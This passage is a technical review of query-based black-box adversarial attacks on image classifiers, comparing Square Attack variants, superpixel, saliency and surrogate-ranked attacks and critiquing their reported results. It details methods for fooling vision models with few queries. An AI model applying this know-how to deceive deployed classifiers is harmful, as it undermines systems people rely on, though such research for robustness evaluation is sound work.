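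The same two networks also worked on ImageNet without retraining. After 500 queries, Meta Square Attack reduced the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 52.5%, while AutoAttack's schedule reduced it to 54.6% and the original schedule to 59.8%. AutoAttack's settings alone therefore gave most of the improvement over the original schedule. After 5,000 queries, Meta Square Attack reached 45.8%, more than two points below either hand-made schedule.

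For normally trained ImageNet models, Yatsura and colleagues compared Meta Square Attack only with the original schedule, at ε = 0.05. On ResNet-50, Meta Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 2.9% after 500 queries, compared with 8.8% for the original schedule. On Inception v3, it did better after 500 queries (10.2% compared with 16.6%) but slightly worse after 5,000 (1.3% compared with 1.0%).

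The largest gains were in targeted attacks. After 2,500 queries on ResNet-50, the original schedule failed to produce the chosen class for 62.5% of all test images, and Meta Square Attack failed for 27.8%. Neither figure includes images that the model misclassified at the start. But the original schedule started with p = 0.01 in this test, a value that Andriushchenko and colleagues used with a budget of 100,000 queries. When compressed into 2,500 queries, the schedule starts with squares about 22 pixels wide and halves their area five times in the first 500 queries. A larger starting p might have narrowed the gap.

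### Shrinking more slowly while changes succeed

To see what the size network had learned, Yatsura and colleagues fed it artificial success rates. When they kept the rate constant, the network shrank the squares over time, but more slowly when the rate was high. If large squares still succeed often, the coarse pattern probably isn't finished, so there is no reason to move on to details yet.

The result also supports shrinking the area, since the network could have learned to keep the size constant or increase it. The ablation in the Square Attack paper doesn't test a constant size, so it doesn't show whether shrinking is better than keeping the size fixed.

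In another test, squares succeeded 40% of the time if they were no larger than a hidden target size and 10% of the time otherwise. The target stayed constant in one version and decreased linearly in another. The sizes the network chose followed both targets reasonably well, although neither target resembled the attacks it had trained on. The network can therefore react to its second input instead of repeating one schedule.

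It is unclear how much this reaction contributes to the results. The learned sizes could have done better mainly because their average schedule was better than the hand-made ones. The experiments don't include a version of the network that sees only the time elapsed, which would settle the question. If that version did equally well, a better fixed schedule would be enough and the attack wouldn't need to track its success rate.

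### Adaptive sizes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work treats size in different ways. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), which studies how an attack should settle on a wrong class, still describes Square Attack by its shrinking schedule. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) makes size part of the search by optimising the side length and position of every square in a set, with each value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This needs no schedule, but each square adds three variables to the search.

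An attack can also start with a small area and enlarge it. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) places a visible patch in an image to fool an object detector, and enlarges the patch as the attack proceeds. On the YOLO detector, enlarging the patch sooner cut the median number of queries from 1,079 to 529, with the same success rate.

It makes sense for the two kinds of attack to change the area in opposite directions. A larger patch is easier to see, so a patch attack should make it only as large as necessary. Square Attack can start with large squares because, under the L∞ limit, nearly every pixel already differs from the original by ε, and updating a larger region doesn't make the perturbation stronger or more visible.

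## Does it help if areas follow the colours in the image?

Grid blocks and random squares don't follow the colours in the image. A square on the edge of a dog's ear may cover both ear and grass, and the attack has to change both in the same direction. That may waste queries, because Liu and colleagues found that the more adjacent pixels differ in value, the less often their gradients have the same sign. Superpixel Attack, which Oe and colleagues first presented in 2023, uses regions that follow the colours. It did better than four earlier attacks on nearly all the models they tested. But it also searches differently from those attacks, so its regions may explain only part of the improvement.

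Superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, had already appeared in a white-box attack. In *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2020) gave all the pixels in a superpixel the same perturbation and changed only the salient parts of the image. They wanted to make the perturbation robust, not to save queries. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel doesn't match the smooth areas of a photograph, so image processing can weaken it and detectors can find it. Dong and colleagues report that perturbations with one value per superpixel are much more robust to both. However, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes an intuitive trade-off in which more superpixels make an attack stronger but less robust.

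Oe and colleagues use superpixels only to decide which values to change together in one query. The final perturbation can contain both positive and negative values within a superpixel.

### How SLIC divides an image

Superpixel Attack uses a common segmentation algorithm called SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). SLIC places centres at equal intervals across the image and assigns each pixel to the most similar centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats the process. Apart from a rule that prevents negative values, the distance between a pixel and a centre is

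k = k_colour + α · k_space.

Here k_colour is the distance between their colours in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for hue, and k_space is the distance between their positions. The weight α, usually 10, controls how much position matters compared with colour.

SLIC software normally measures k_space relative to the spacing of the centres. Suppose a pixel lies half a spacing from centre A, with a colour difference of 30, and a full spacing from centre B, with a colour difference of 5. With α = 10, the distances to A and B are 35 and 15, so the pixel joins B, which has the more similar colour. With α = 100, they are 80 and 105, so it joins A, which is closer. At α = 1,000, colour hardly matters and the regions are equal squares.

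### The attack, query by query

The attack works like this:

1. Start with every value at +ε and the best loss at −∞. Flip the whole image to −ε and send the first query.
2. Divide the original image into at most four superpixels. Each superpixel in each colour channel is one update region, which gives up to 12 regions.
3. Take the regions in random order. Flip the signs in each one and keep the flip unless the loss falls.
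4. After testing every region once, divide the image again with a limit four times as high, and return to step 3.

Any loss is higher than −∞, so the attack always keeps the first flip. In effect, it starts from a uniformly darker image, as the Parsimonious attack does, and never tests the brighter one.

The segmentation needs no queries because the attacker already has the image. Oe and colleagues found that computing the superpixels took less time than running the model, and that in an attack of 1,000 queries it took a very small share of the attack's total time.

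The table shows the levels for an image 224 pixels wide. The last column gives the width of a square with the same area as an average superpixel.

| Limit on superpixels | Regions | Last query of the level | Equivalent width |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole image | 1 | 1 | 224 pixels |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 112 |
| 16 | 48 | 61 | 56 |
| 64 | 192 | 253 | 28 |
| 256 | 768 | 1,021 | 14 |

These are upper limits, because SLIC can return fewer superpixels than the maximum. If it returns the full number, an attack with 100 queries ends after testing 39 of the 192 regions at the 64-superpixel level. With 1,000 queries, the attack ends 21 queries before completing the 256-superpixel level.

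The attack computes each level's superpixels from scratch, so a small superpixel can overlap two larger ones and start with mixed signs. Suppose it contains 100 values whose gradients are all +1, with 70 values set to +ε and 30 to −ε. Flipping all the signs would leave only 30 correct, so the attack rejects the flip, and the 30 wrong signs remain until a finer level separates them from the rest. Setting all 100 values to +ε would correct them immediately. The Parsimonious attack avoids this problem because every small block lies inside a larger one and so starts with a single sign.

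### Does colour predict the sign of the gradient?

Superpixels should save queries if the gradient tends to change sign where the colour changes. The following example shows a row of 12 pixels, five dark (d) and seven bright (b), with two possible gradients. All the gradients have the same size.

```
colour               d d d d d b b b b b b b
superpixels          1 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 2
grid blocks          1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 3
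gradient, case A     + + + + + − − − − − − −
gradient, case B     + + + + + + + + − − − −
```

In case A, the gradient changes sign at the edge between dark and bright. With one sign per region, two superpixels can get all 12 signs right, while three grid blocks can get only 11. In case B, the gradient changes sign inside the bright area. The grid blocks can now get all 12 right, but the superpixels can get only nine.

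There are reasons to expect real images to be more like case A. A convolutional filter gives the same response wherever the image looks the same, so the model processes the pixels in an evenly coloured area in similar ways. At an edge, different filters respond, and the gradient is more likely to change. But similar processing doesn't guarantee that the gradient has the same sign throughout an even area. It could repeat a pattern of positive and negative values, as in the chessboard patterns that other researchers have found in ResNet-50.

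The count by Liu and colleagues is more direct evidence, but it covers only 50 images and only pairs of adjacent pixels. At the 64-superpixel level, an average region contains 784 pixels, most of them far apart. Signs could agree between neighbours and still change several times across a region.

A researcher with access to a model's weights could test this without running an attack. For any way of dividing the image into regions, the ratio

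Σ_A |Σ g_i| / Σ |g_i|

compares the largest gain possible with one sign per region to the largest gain possible with a separate sign for every value. The inner sum in the numerator runs over the values in region A, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole image. The ratio is 1 when all gradients within each region agree. In case A, it is 1 for the superpixels and 0.83 for the grid. In case B, it is 0.5 for the superpixels and 1 for the grid.

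If the ratio were usually higher for superpixels than for the same number of squares, this would support the explanation behind Superpixel Attack. No published study seems to have measured this ratio. Oe and colleagues argue that colour should guide the choice of region because it influences which perturbation to add, but they measure success rates, not gradients.

### Changing only the regions

Oe and colleagues ran one experiment in which only the regions varied. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 5,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 4/255, 500 queries per image and a single random seed. They used the search described above and changed the regions by setting α to ±0.1, ±1, ±10, ±100 and ±1,000, trying each value with and without forcing every region to be connected.

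A negative α makes distant pixels count as more similar, which can scatter a region across the image. The experiment therefore tested regions ranging from scattered ones to equal squares, with ordinary superpixels in between. Oe and colleagues found that the attack worked best when regions were compact and varied little in colour.

They measured variation in colour with a quantity called intra-cluster variation (ICV). For a region of n pixels with colours I(p) and average colour μ, it is

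√(Σ (I(p) − μ)²) / n,

and the score for an attack is the average over all its regions. Dividing by n outside the square root makes the measure depend on region size. If the colours in a region have standard deviation σ, the sum inside the root is nσ², so the result is σ√n / n = σ/√n. A larger region therefore gets a lower value even if its colours vary just as much. With σ = 10, a region of 14 × 14 pixels has a value of 0.71 and one of 28 × 28 has a value of 0.36.

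This matters because SLIC doesn't always return the same number of regions. A setting that produces fewer, larger regions can score better even if the colours within them are no more uniform. Unequal region sizes make the score worse. Two regions of 784 pixels each have an average score of 0.036σ, but regions of 1,468 and 100 pixels, with the same total area, average 0.063σ. Using σ without dividing by √n would have avoided both problems.

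The compactness measure compares the area of a region with the area of a circle that has the same perimeter:

Q = 4π × area / perimeter².

An attack's score is the average Q of its regions, weighted by area. In ordinary geometry, Q is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. However, Oe and colleagues define the perimeter as the number of boundary pixels, which makes small regions look more compact. A square 28 pixels wide has 108 boundary pixels and a Q of 0.84. A square 3 pixels wide has 8 boundary pixels and a Q of 1.77, higher than a circle's.

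These flaws weaken the explanation for the success rates but don't affect the rates themselves. Part of the apparent effect of colour or compactness could come from region size. The scattered regions could also account for much of the overall trend, since the ablation of Square Attack had already shown that scattered pixels work badly. The most important comparison here is between ordinary superpixels (α = 10) and equal squares (α = 1,000), because it keeps the search the same and changes whether the regions follow the image. The experiment tests both, but on only one model.

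### The comparison on 19 models

For the main comparison, Oe and colleagues used 19 ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public collection of models and robustness tests. One was a normally trained ResNet-50, and the other 18 had some form of defensive training. They compared Superpixel Attack with Parsimonious attack, Square Attack, SignHunter and Accelerated SignHunter, using 5,000 images per model at ε = 4/255, again with one seed.

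On average, Superpixel Attack beat the best of the four other attacks by 1.65 percentage points in success rate after 100 queries, and by 2.10 points after 1,000. The table shows the success rates on six of the models, which had defensive training unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Best other attack, 100 queries | Superpixel, 100 queries | Best other attack, 1,000 queries | Superpixel, 1,000 queries |
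|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.58% | 56.06% | 58.72% | 61.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.92% | 45.26% | 48.92% | 51.84% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 31.40% | 33.48% | 35.50% | 37.58% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.78% | 26.88% | 28.92% | 30.20% |
| Swin-L | 24.62% | 26.06% | 28.18% | 29.90% |
| ResNet-50, normally trained | 50.08% | 47.52% | 84.64% | 87.28% |

After 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack was ahead on all 19 models, by 1.28 to 3.34 points. The best and second-best of the other attacks differed by only 0.71 points on average.

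A lead of 2.10 points corresponds to 105 of the 5,000 images. All the attacks used the same images, so the choice of images probably doesn't explain the lead. If two attacks had different outcomes on 6% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would be about 0.35 points. The 19 results aren't independent, though, because the attacks used the same images and seed for every model.

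The exception was the normally trained ResNet-50, where Superpixel Attack was 2.56 points behind SignHunter and two images behind Square Attack after 100 queries. The starting pattern may be part of the reason. Superpixel Attack starts from a uniformly darker image, as does Parsimonious attack, which reached only 33.92% on this model. Square Attack starts with stripes, and SignHunter soon produces horizontal bands, which may have a similar effect on convolutional networks. After 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack was 2.64 points ahead of Square Attack, the next best attack.

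The success rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack. These images add the same amount to every attack's rate, so they don't change the lead in percentage points, but they make the relative lead look smaller than it is.

Suppose the ResNet-50 in the second row of the table had a clean accuracy of 63.4%, like the robust ResNet-50 that Yatsura and colleagues attacked. The best other attack would then have caused new errors on 12.3% of all images and Superpixel Attack on 15.2%. The lead of 2.92 points would amount to about 24% more images with new errors.

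### Other explanations for the lead

The main comparison changes both the regions and the search, so it doesn't show how much the superpixels contribute. Parsimonious attack is the closest of the four to Superpixel Attack, since both start from the same darker image and use compact regions that get smaller. On the 18 models with defensive training, Superpixel Attack led it by an average of 2.1 points after 1,000 queries. But Parsimonious attack uses about 64 queries to measure gains before it makes its first change. By then, Superpixel Attack has already tested the whole image at two coarse levels, so it might have been ahead even with square regions.

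The comparison with SignHunter has a similar problem. SignHunter is at a disadvantage because it changes long strips, and compact squares could have removed that disadvantage without using colour information.

For Square Attack, the settings are the main concern. Oe and colleagues say they kept each attack's original hyperparameters, but they don't give the size of the first square or say whether they adjusted the schedule to the shorter budgets. The original Square Attack paper used p = 0.05 for normally trained ImageNet models, while nearly all the models here were robust. The library Torchattacks uses p = 0.8 by default and adjusts the schedule to the budget. These choices lead to very different region widths during an attack of 1,000 queries:

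| Query | Superpixel Attack, equivalent width | Square, p = 0.05, adjusted | Square, p = 0.05, not adjusted | Square, Torchattacks default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 112 pixels | 25 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
| 40 | 56 | 18 | 35 | 71 |
| 150 | 28 | 13 | 25 | 35 |
| 700 | 14 | 4 | 18 | 13 |

If Oe and colleagues used p = 0.05 and adjusted the schedule, Square Attack's regions were much smaller than the superpixels throughout the attack. The squares it tried in 1,000 queries would have had a total area about 1.8 times that of the image, while Superpixel Attack tested every part of the image almost five times. With the Torchattacks default, the squares are about the same size as the superpixels.

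Using larger squares could change the ranking. After 500 queries on their adversarially trained ResNet-50, Yatsura and colleagues found that AutoAttack's schedule of larger squares lowered accuracy by 5.2 points more than the original schedule. Superpixel Attack's average lead over Square Attack after 1,000 queries was 2.6 points. Square Attack with larger squares might therefore have matched Superpixel Attack on some models, or overtaken it. Superpixel Attack would still lead Parsimonious attack, but it would no longer clearly be the best of the five.

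Oe and colleagues also left out two earlier attacks that had improved on these methods, CorrAttack from 2020 and Meta Square Attack from 2021.

The simplest way to isolate the effect of colour would be to run Superpixel Attack on all 19 models with α = 10 and again with α = 1,000, changing nothing but the regions. Using several seeds would show how much the results depend on the random order. A second test could apply each image's superpixel map to a different image, so that the regions keep their irregular shapes and sizes but no longer follow the colours. If the attack did equally well with the wrong map, colour wouldn't be the reason for its success.

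### Results from other researchers

No independent group seems to have repeated the 19-model comparison. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026), which presents another superpixel attack, reports that Superpixel Attack fooled Inception v3 on 87.2% of 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

Ho and colleagues say that superpixel attacks generally have lower success rates than attacks that don't use superpixels, and they list Superpixel Attack at 87.2% and Square Attack at 92.9%. This appears to contradict the ranking by Oe and colleagues, but the two figures may not be comparable. Square Attack's success rate and the mean of 1,100 queries listed with it match the results that Andriushchenko and colleagues published for the attack under an L2 limit. Superpixel Attack was designed for an L∞ limit, and Ho and colleagues don't state the limit or the query budget behind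 its success rate.

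## Can the attack find out where in the image to look?

Square Attack places its squares at random, and so does Meta Square Attack, which learns only their size and signs. If changing a dog's face affects the score more than changing the grass behind it, an attack could begin with the face, but the attacker would first have to find out that the face matters. They can guess from the image, query the target model, or compute gradients on a surrogate, a second model whose weights they have.

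Searching for the right areas helps only if it saves more queries than it uses. If an attack needs n queries when it changes areas in random order, and a better order saves a share s of them, finding that order must take fewer than s × n queries. On a normally trained ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, Square Attack averages 73 queries. An order that halved this number would save about 36, so using 50 queries to find it would increase the total. In an attack that takes 5,000 queries, a 50-query search would help if the order it found saved more than 1%.

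Ordinary trials show where to look with fewer extra queries, because each one tests a region and may also improve the perturbation. CorrAttack gets most of its information about where to look from these trials.

Even if some areas influence the score more than others, knowing which ones may not help an attack much. Under an L∞ limit, the attack may change every pixel by up to ε, so it gains nothing by leaving the background unchanged. Locating the influential areas is useful only if trying them first saves more queries than the attack uses to find them.

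### Saliency Attack: change only the main object

In *Saliency Attack*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) guess the influential area from the picture alone, without using any queries. They run a salient object detector, a network that marks the main object in a picture, and allow changes only to pixels with a saliency score of at least 0.1 out of 1.

Their aim was to make the perturbation hard to see, not to save queries. Pixels therefore start unchanged, and the attack leaves as many of them alone as it can:

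1. Divide the image, resized to 256 × 256, into blocks 16 pixels wide, and ignore everything outside the salient area.
2. Try both +ε and −ε on each block, and rank the blocks by the better result.
3. Keep the best block if it raises the loss. Split it into four, try flipping each quarter, and continue with the best one until no smaller flip helps.
4. Go back to the next-best block. After working through the blocks, start again with blocks half as wide.

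The salient area covers about 35% of the average image, equivalent to 91 blocks. The ranking tries both signs for each block, so it takes at least about 180 queries before the attack keeps its first change.

(The printed pseudocode compares the next-best block's old result with the new best loss, which it can never beat. Taken literally, the attack could change only about 0.5% of the image. The reported average is around 3%, so the actual program presumably tests these blocks again.)

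Dai and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 10,000 images with ε = 0.05. They also tested versions of Square Attack and Parsimonious attack that change only the salient area. They measured visibility with a score called most apparent distortion and counted a perturbation as hard to see if it scored 30 or less.

| Attack | Success, 3,000 queries | Success, 10,000 queries | Success and hard to see, 10,000 queries | Pixels changed, 10,000 queries |
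|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 98.3% | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% |
| Square, salient area only | 87.5% | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% |
| Parsimonious | 92.4% | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Parsimonious, salient area only | 88.9% | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% |
| Saliency Attack | 84.3% | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% |

Saliency Attack fooled the model least often, but its changes were much harder to see, mostly because it changed so few pixels. Restricting Square Attack to the salient area helped it only moderately, and the same restriction slightly reduced the share of images on which Parsimonious attack succeeded with a hard-to-see change. The threshold of 30 for counting a change as hard to see is somewhat subjective, because Dai and colleagues chose it by looking at example images.

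*CAMERAS* (2021) reports a similar effect for a white-box attack. Limiting PGD to the most important areas made the perturbation much less visible at ε = 12/255 without reducing the share of images that fooled the model.

### The background can fool the model too

To test whether salient areas matter more, Dai and colleagues ran the same search on different parts of 1,000 images:

| Area the attack may change | Mean queries | Success | Success and hard to see |
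|---|---|---|---|
| salient area | 1,958 | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| whole image | 2,563 | 95.5% | 79.6% |
| everything except the salient area | 3,128 | 78.2% | 57.0% |

The attack did worse in the background than in the salient area, although the background is larger, so the salient area seems to have more influence per pixel. But changing only the background still fooled the model on 78.2% of the images.

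An older result also suggests that influential pixels are only partly predictable. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) compared the pixels chosen by a greedy search with a saliency map computed from the model's gradients. The top 10% of pixels in the map included just over 23% of the search's choices, which is more than twice what chance would give but still leaves out most of them.

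Searching only the salient area cut the mean number of queries by 24% compared with searching the whole image. It also succeeded on fewer images, but this explains little of the reduction. Even if the whole-image search had used 10,000 queries on each additional image where it succeeded, excluding those images would lower its mean only to about 2,400.

Even so, Saliency Attack needs a mean of 1,958 queries, about ten times the 197 that Andriushchenko and colleagues report for Square Attack on Inception v3 at the same ε. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their refinement needs more queries than attacks that change the whole image.

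Square Attack failed more often when it avoided the background. Failures rose from 1.7% to 12.5% of images with 3,000 queries, and from 0.4% to 4.0% with 10,000. That makes failures seven to ten times as common, though Dai and colleagues describe the loss of success as small. They don't report query counts for these versions, so it isn't clear whether the attack became faster on the images where it still succeeded.

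A simple calculation shows how knowing the salient area can save queries on some images and cause failures on others. Suppose the salient area contains 35% of the regions and 60% of the total possible gain in loss. Within each area, every region has the same gain. The attack tests one region at a time until the loss has risen enough:

| Gain needed, as a share of the total | Random order | Salient regions first | Salient regions only |
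|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | tests 30% of regions | tests 17.5% | tests 17.5% |
| 70% | tests 70% of regions | tests 51% | fails |

Trying the salient regions first and then the rest is never worse than trying only the salient regions, and it can still succeed when those aren't enough. Under an L∞ limit, a saliency map should therefore set the order in which the attack tries regions, without excluding any. Dai and colleagues didn't test a version of Square Attack that does this.

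### SPARC: hide parts of the image and watch the score

A salient object detector can find a dog, but it can't show which parts of the dog the target model relies on. SPARC, the superpixel attack by Ho and colleagues, uses queries to find this out. It divides the image into superpixels, hides random combinations of them and records the model's score for its original prediction. With N random masks, the importance of superpixel k is

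importance(k) ≈ (1 / (N × q)) Σ f(image with mask i) × M_i(k),

where f is the score, M_i(k) is 1 if mask i leaves the superpixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and q is the probability that a superpixel stays visible. A superpixel ranks high if the score tends to be high when it is visible.

SPARC then changes the superpixels in order of importance, about 5% of them at a time. More important superpixels get a larger share of a fixed L1 budget, which limits the sum of all absolute changes. If this doesn't fool the model, the attack changes the top 5% of superpixels more strongly, while keeping the overall change within an L2 limit. For targeted attacks, it also collects images of the target class and uses their differences from the original image as possible directions of change.

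On 1,000 correctly classified images, SPARC fooled Inception v3 99.6% of the time and needed a mean of 72 queries. In targeted attacks, it succeeded 65.7% of the time, with a mean of 1,614 queries.

**The comparison with other attacks.** In the table by Ho and colleagues, Square Attack's untargeted figures match its published results for an L2 limit of 5, but the attacks didn't all share that limit:

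| Attack | Untargeted: mean queries, mean L2 size, success | Targeted: mean queries, mean L2 size, success |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 997, 3.96, 96.5% | 5,075, 8.42, 63.4% |
| Square | 1,100, 5.0, 92.9% | 16,746, 3.0, 78.0% |
| BABIES-DCT | 1,907, 5.0, 87.9% | 9,429, 12.0, 99.2% |
| SPARC | 72, 2.62, 99.6% | 1,614, 0.48, 65.7% |

SPARC's perturbations are the smallest on average, but its second stage allows an L2 size of up to 20, four times the limit for Square Attack in the untargeted test. Square Attack uses almost all of its limit on every image, while SPARC can make small changes to easy images and much larger ones to hard images. The targeted results are even harder to compare, because BABIES-DCT's perturbations had an average L2 size four times that of Square Attack's.

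SPARC also has no L∞ limit, so it can change individual pixels a lot. The square of the L2 size can't exceed the L1 size multiplied by the largest single change. If a perturbation has an L2 size of 2.62 and stays within SPARC's L1 budget of 20, at least one value must therefore change by 0.34. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is nearly seven times an ε of 0.05. (Attacks that reach the second stage may exceed the L1 budget, so this is only a rough guide.)

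Ho and colleagues say that their mean of 72 queries includes those used for the importance map, but they don't give the number of masks or superpixels. If every attack uses the same number of masks, that number must be below 72. One pass through the superpixels takes about 20 queries if the attack changes 5% of them at a time and queries once after each change. With 50 masks, the total would be about 70, so a mean of 72 is possible.

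So few masks would give only a rough ranking, though. Suppose there are K superpixels, each adds the same amount a to the score, and each mask hides a random half of them. The difference between the average score with a superpixel visible and the average score with it hidden is then a, with a standard error of about

a √(K / N).

With 100 superpixels and 50 masks, the error is 1.4a, larger than the effect. A superpixel with ten times the usual influence would still stand out, but the ranking of the others would be mostly noise. Hiding each superpixel separately would avoid this noise but take 101 queries, more than SPARC's reported mean for the entire attack.

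Even an exact ranking might not suit an attack that makes small changes. Hiding an area removes all of its content, whereas an L∞ attack changes each value by at most ε. Hiding an area can change the model's output a lot even when the gradient there is small. The masks also don't show whether to add or subtract ε.

Ho and colleagues argue that a good order reduces the number of queries from roughly the total number of superpixels to the much smaller number the attack has to change. They leave the masks out of this argument. They also don't compare their ranking with a random order, so SPARC's speed could come mostly from the size of its changes.

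### GreedyPixel: let a surrogate model set the order

An attack can use a surrogate model to rank pixels without querying the target. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) computes the surrogate's loss gradient for the original image, adds up the absolute gradients in each pixel's three colour channels, and sorts the pixels from highest to lowest sum.

The attack starts from the unchanged image and works through this list. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three channels and keeps the best one if it improves the loss. One pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on an image 224 pixels wide. With 20,000 queries, the attack reaches only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in the larger image.

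Testing all eight combinations finds the best one even when the channels interact. If the loss were linear, three queries per pixel would be enough. The attack could try +ε in one channel at a time and, whenever the loss fell, choose −ε without testing it. (Wang and colleagues run the eight queries in parallel, which saves time but not queries.)

They claim that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can improve the loss. This isn't true in general, because later changes can make an earlier choice harmful, as happened to block A in the Parsimonious attack example. The guarantee holds only after a full pass in which the attack accepts no changes. Repeated passes eventually reach that point, because the number of possible patterns is finite and every accepted change improves the loss. Even then, the result may not be a global optimum, since changing two pixels together might still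 help. On a 224-pixel-wide image, however, the usual query budget is too small for even one pass.

With ε = 4/255 and up to 20,000 queries per image, the results were:

| Target | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1,997 |
| VGG19-BN, ImageNet | 84.7% | 6,662 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 37.8% | 16,096 |

On ResNet-50, the success rate rose to 98.1% with a budget of 100,000 queries. The mean query counts change with the budget in a way that suggests they include failed attacks, each counted at the full budget. If so, the successful attacks on ResNet-50 in the table averaged about 8,600 queries. Square Attack averaged 652 queries on a ResNet-50 at the same ε, although with different images and possibly different weights. Wang and colleagues describe GreedyPixel as the strongest black-box attack to date but don't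 include Square Attack in their comparison.

Their test of different orders is more useful here, because it changes only the ranking and keeps the same L∞ limit:

| Source of the order | ResNet-50: mean queries, success | CIFAR-10: mean queries, success |
|---|---|---|
| target model's own gradient | 7,826, 86.1% | 1,510, 100% |
| best surrogate | 13,152, 60.0% | 1,997, 100% |
| worst surrogate | 13,563, 57.6% | 2,052, 100% |
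| random | 14,149, 54.9% | 2,220, 100% |

Trying influential pixels first saves queries, but it saves far more when the pixels are ranked using the target's own gradient than when they are ranked using a surrogate model. On ResNet-50, the target's gradient cut the mean number of queries by 45%, while the best surrogate cut it by only 7%. On CIFAR-10, the savings were 32% and 10%.

Other surrogates might do better. All the surrogates in this test had adversarial training, but these two targets didn't, so the surrogates' gradients may have been quite different from the targets'. Wang and colleagues say that adversarially trained surrogates work better than normally trained ones, but they used a random order to represent the normally trained ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well those would work.

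Some of GreedyPixel's efficiency doesn't depend on the surrogate. An attack that picks one of 1,024 pixels at random each time needs about 7,700 picks on average to visit them all. An attack that follows a fixed list needs 1,024, even if the list is in random order. Wang and colleagues make this point themselves.

They also tested what happens when the attack may change only the highest-ranked pixels on CIFAR-10:

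| Pixels allowed | Success, target's own ranking | Success, surrogate's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 50.3% | 29.9% |
| top 30% | 90.3% | 86.1% |
| top 50% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| all | 100% | 100% |

Even with pixels ranked by the target's own gradient, an attack limited to the top 10% succeeded on only half of the images. As in the tests with salient areas, a ranking works better for choosing which pixels to change first than for restricting which pixels can be changed.

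### Reinforcement learning without a choice of location

Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through rewards, could in principle learn where to place the next square. The RIBA attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, but it has no update regions and never chooses a location.

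For each image, the attack learns a mean and a spread for each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour perturbation. It draws a complete perturbation from these distributions, limits every value to between −ε and +ε, and queries the model. The reward is the log probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class. A network with six hidden neurons learns to predict the reward from the perturbation. The attack then uses these predictions to adjust the means and spreads 120 times before the next query. On ImageNet, it enlarges the 32 × 32 perturbation to fit the image.

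RIBA could still learn indirectly which areas matter. If changes in one part of the perturbation strongly affect the reward, the prediction network should learn to push the means there in the helpful direction. Krone and colleagues don't examine the learned values to see whether this happens.

They compared RIBA with Square Attack using up to 10,000 queries per image:

| Target | RIBA: success, mean queries, median queries | Square: success, mean queries, median queries |
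|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 100%, 107, 50 | 100%, 147, 67 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 99.2%, 239, 66 | 99.6%, 221, 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 100%, 311, 79 | 99.9%, 204, 102 |

RIBA clearly did better on CIFAR-10, but Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on that same ResNet-18 and ran Square Attack with its suggested settings. On ImageNet, Square Attack had the lower mean on both models, but RIBA had the lower median on the vision transformer, perhaps because Square Attack's initial stripes work less well on that model.

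Krone and colleagues also report that RIBA needed fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, with a mean of 2,069 compared with 2,779. But RIBA failed on four more of the 1,000 images, and the query means include only successful attacks. Counting those four failures at 10,000 queries each would remove most or all of the difference.

### How much could a better order save?

GreedyPixel's results give a rough idea of what Square Attack could gain. If knowing the target's gradient saved 45% of the queries, Square Attack's mean query count on the normally trained ResNet-50 would fall from 73 to 40. If a surrogate saved 7%, it would fall to 68. Both savings are smaller than the 50 queries that masking would take. In an attack that takes 5,000 queries, saving 7% would remove 350 queries, which would be worthwhile if the attacker already had a surrogate.

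These estimates may be too high for squares. Single pixels can differ greatly in influence, but a large square averages over many pixels, so squares may differ less. Square Attack's random placement already favours the centre, where the main object often is, so a map of influential areas might add less.

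## What changes under other limits or with label-only answers?

Location matters more under other limits than under an L∞ limit. If an attacker can change only 50 pixels, or can make only a fixed total amount of change, they have to choose where to make the changes. With label-only answers, the attacker can still change one region at a time but can't compare scores to see whether the change helped.

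### An L2 limit makes regions compete

An L2 limit restricts the length of the whole perturbation, √(Σ δ_i²), to at most ε. In the linear approximation, the best perturbation is no longer a pattern of +ε and −ε. It is

δ_i = ε g_i / |g|,

where |g| is the length of the gradient vector. Each value changes in proportion to its gradient, and the total gain is ε|g|.

Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, whose gradients have lengths 4 and 3, and the perturbation follows the gradient within each region:

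| Size of the perturbation in A | Size in B | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 4ε |
| 0.6ε | 0.8ε | 4.8ε |
| 0.8ε | 0.6ε | 5ε |

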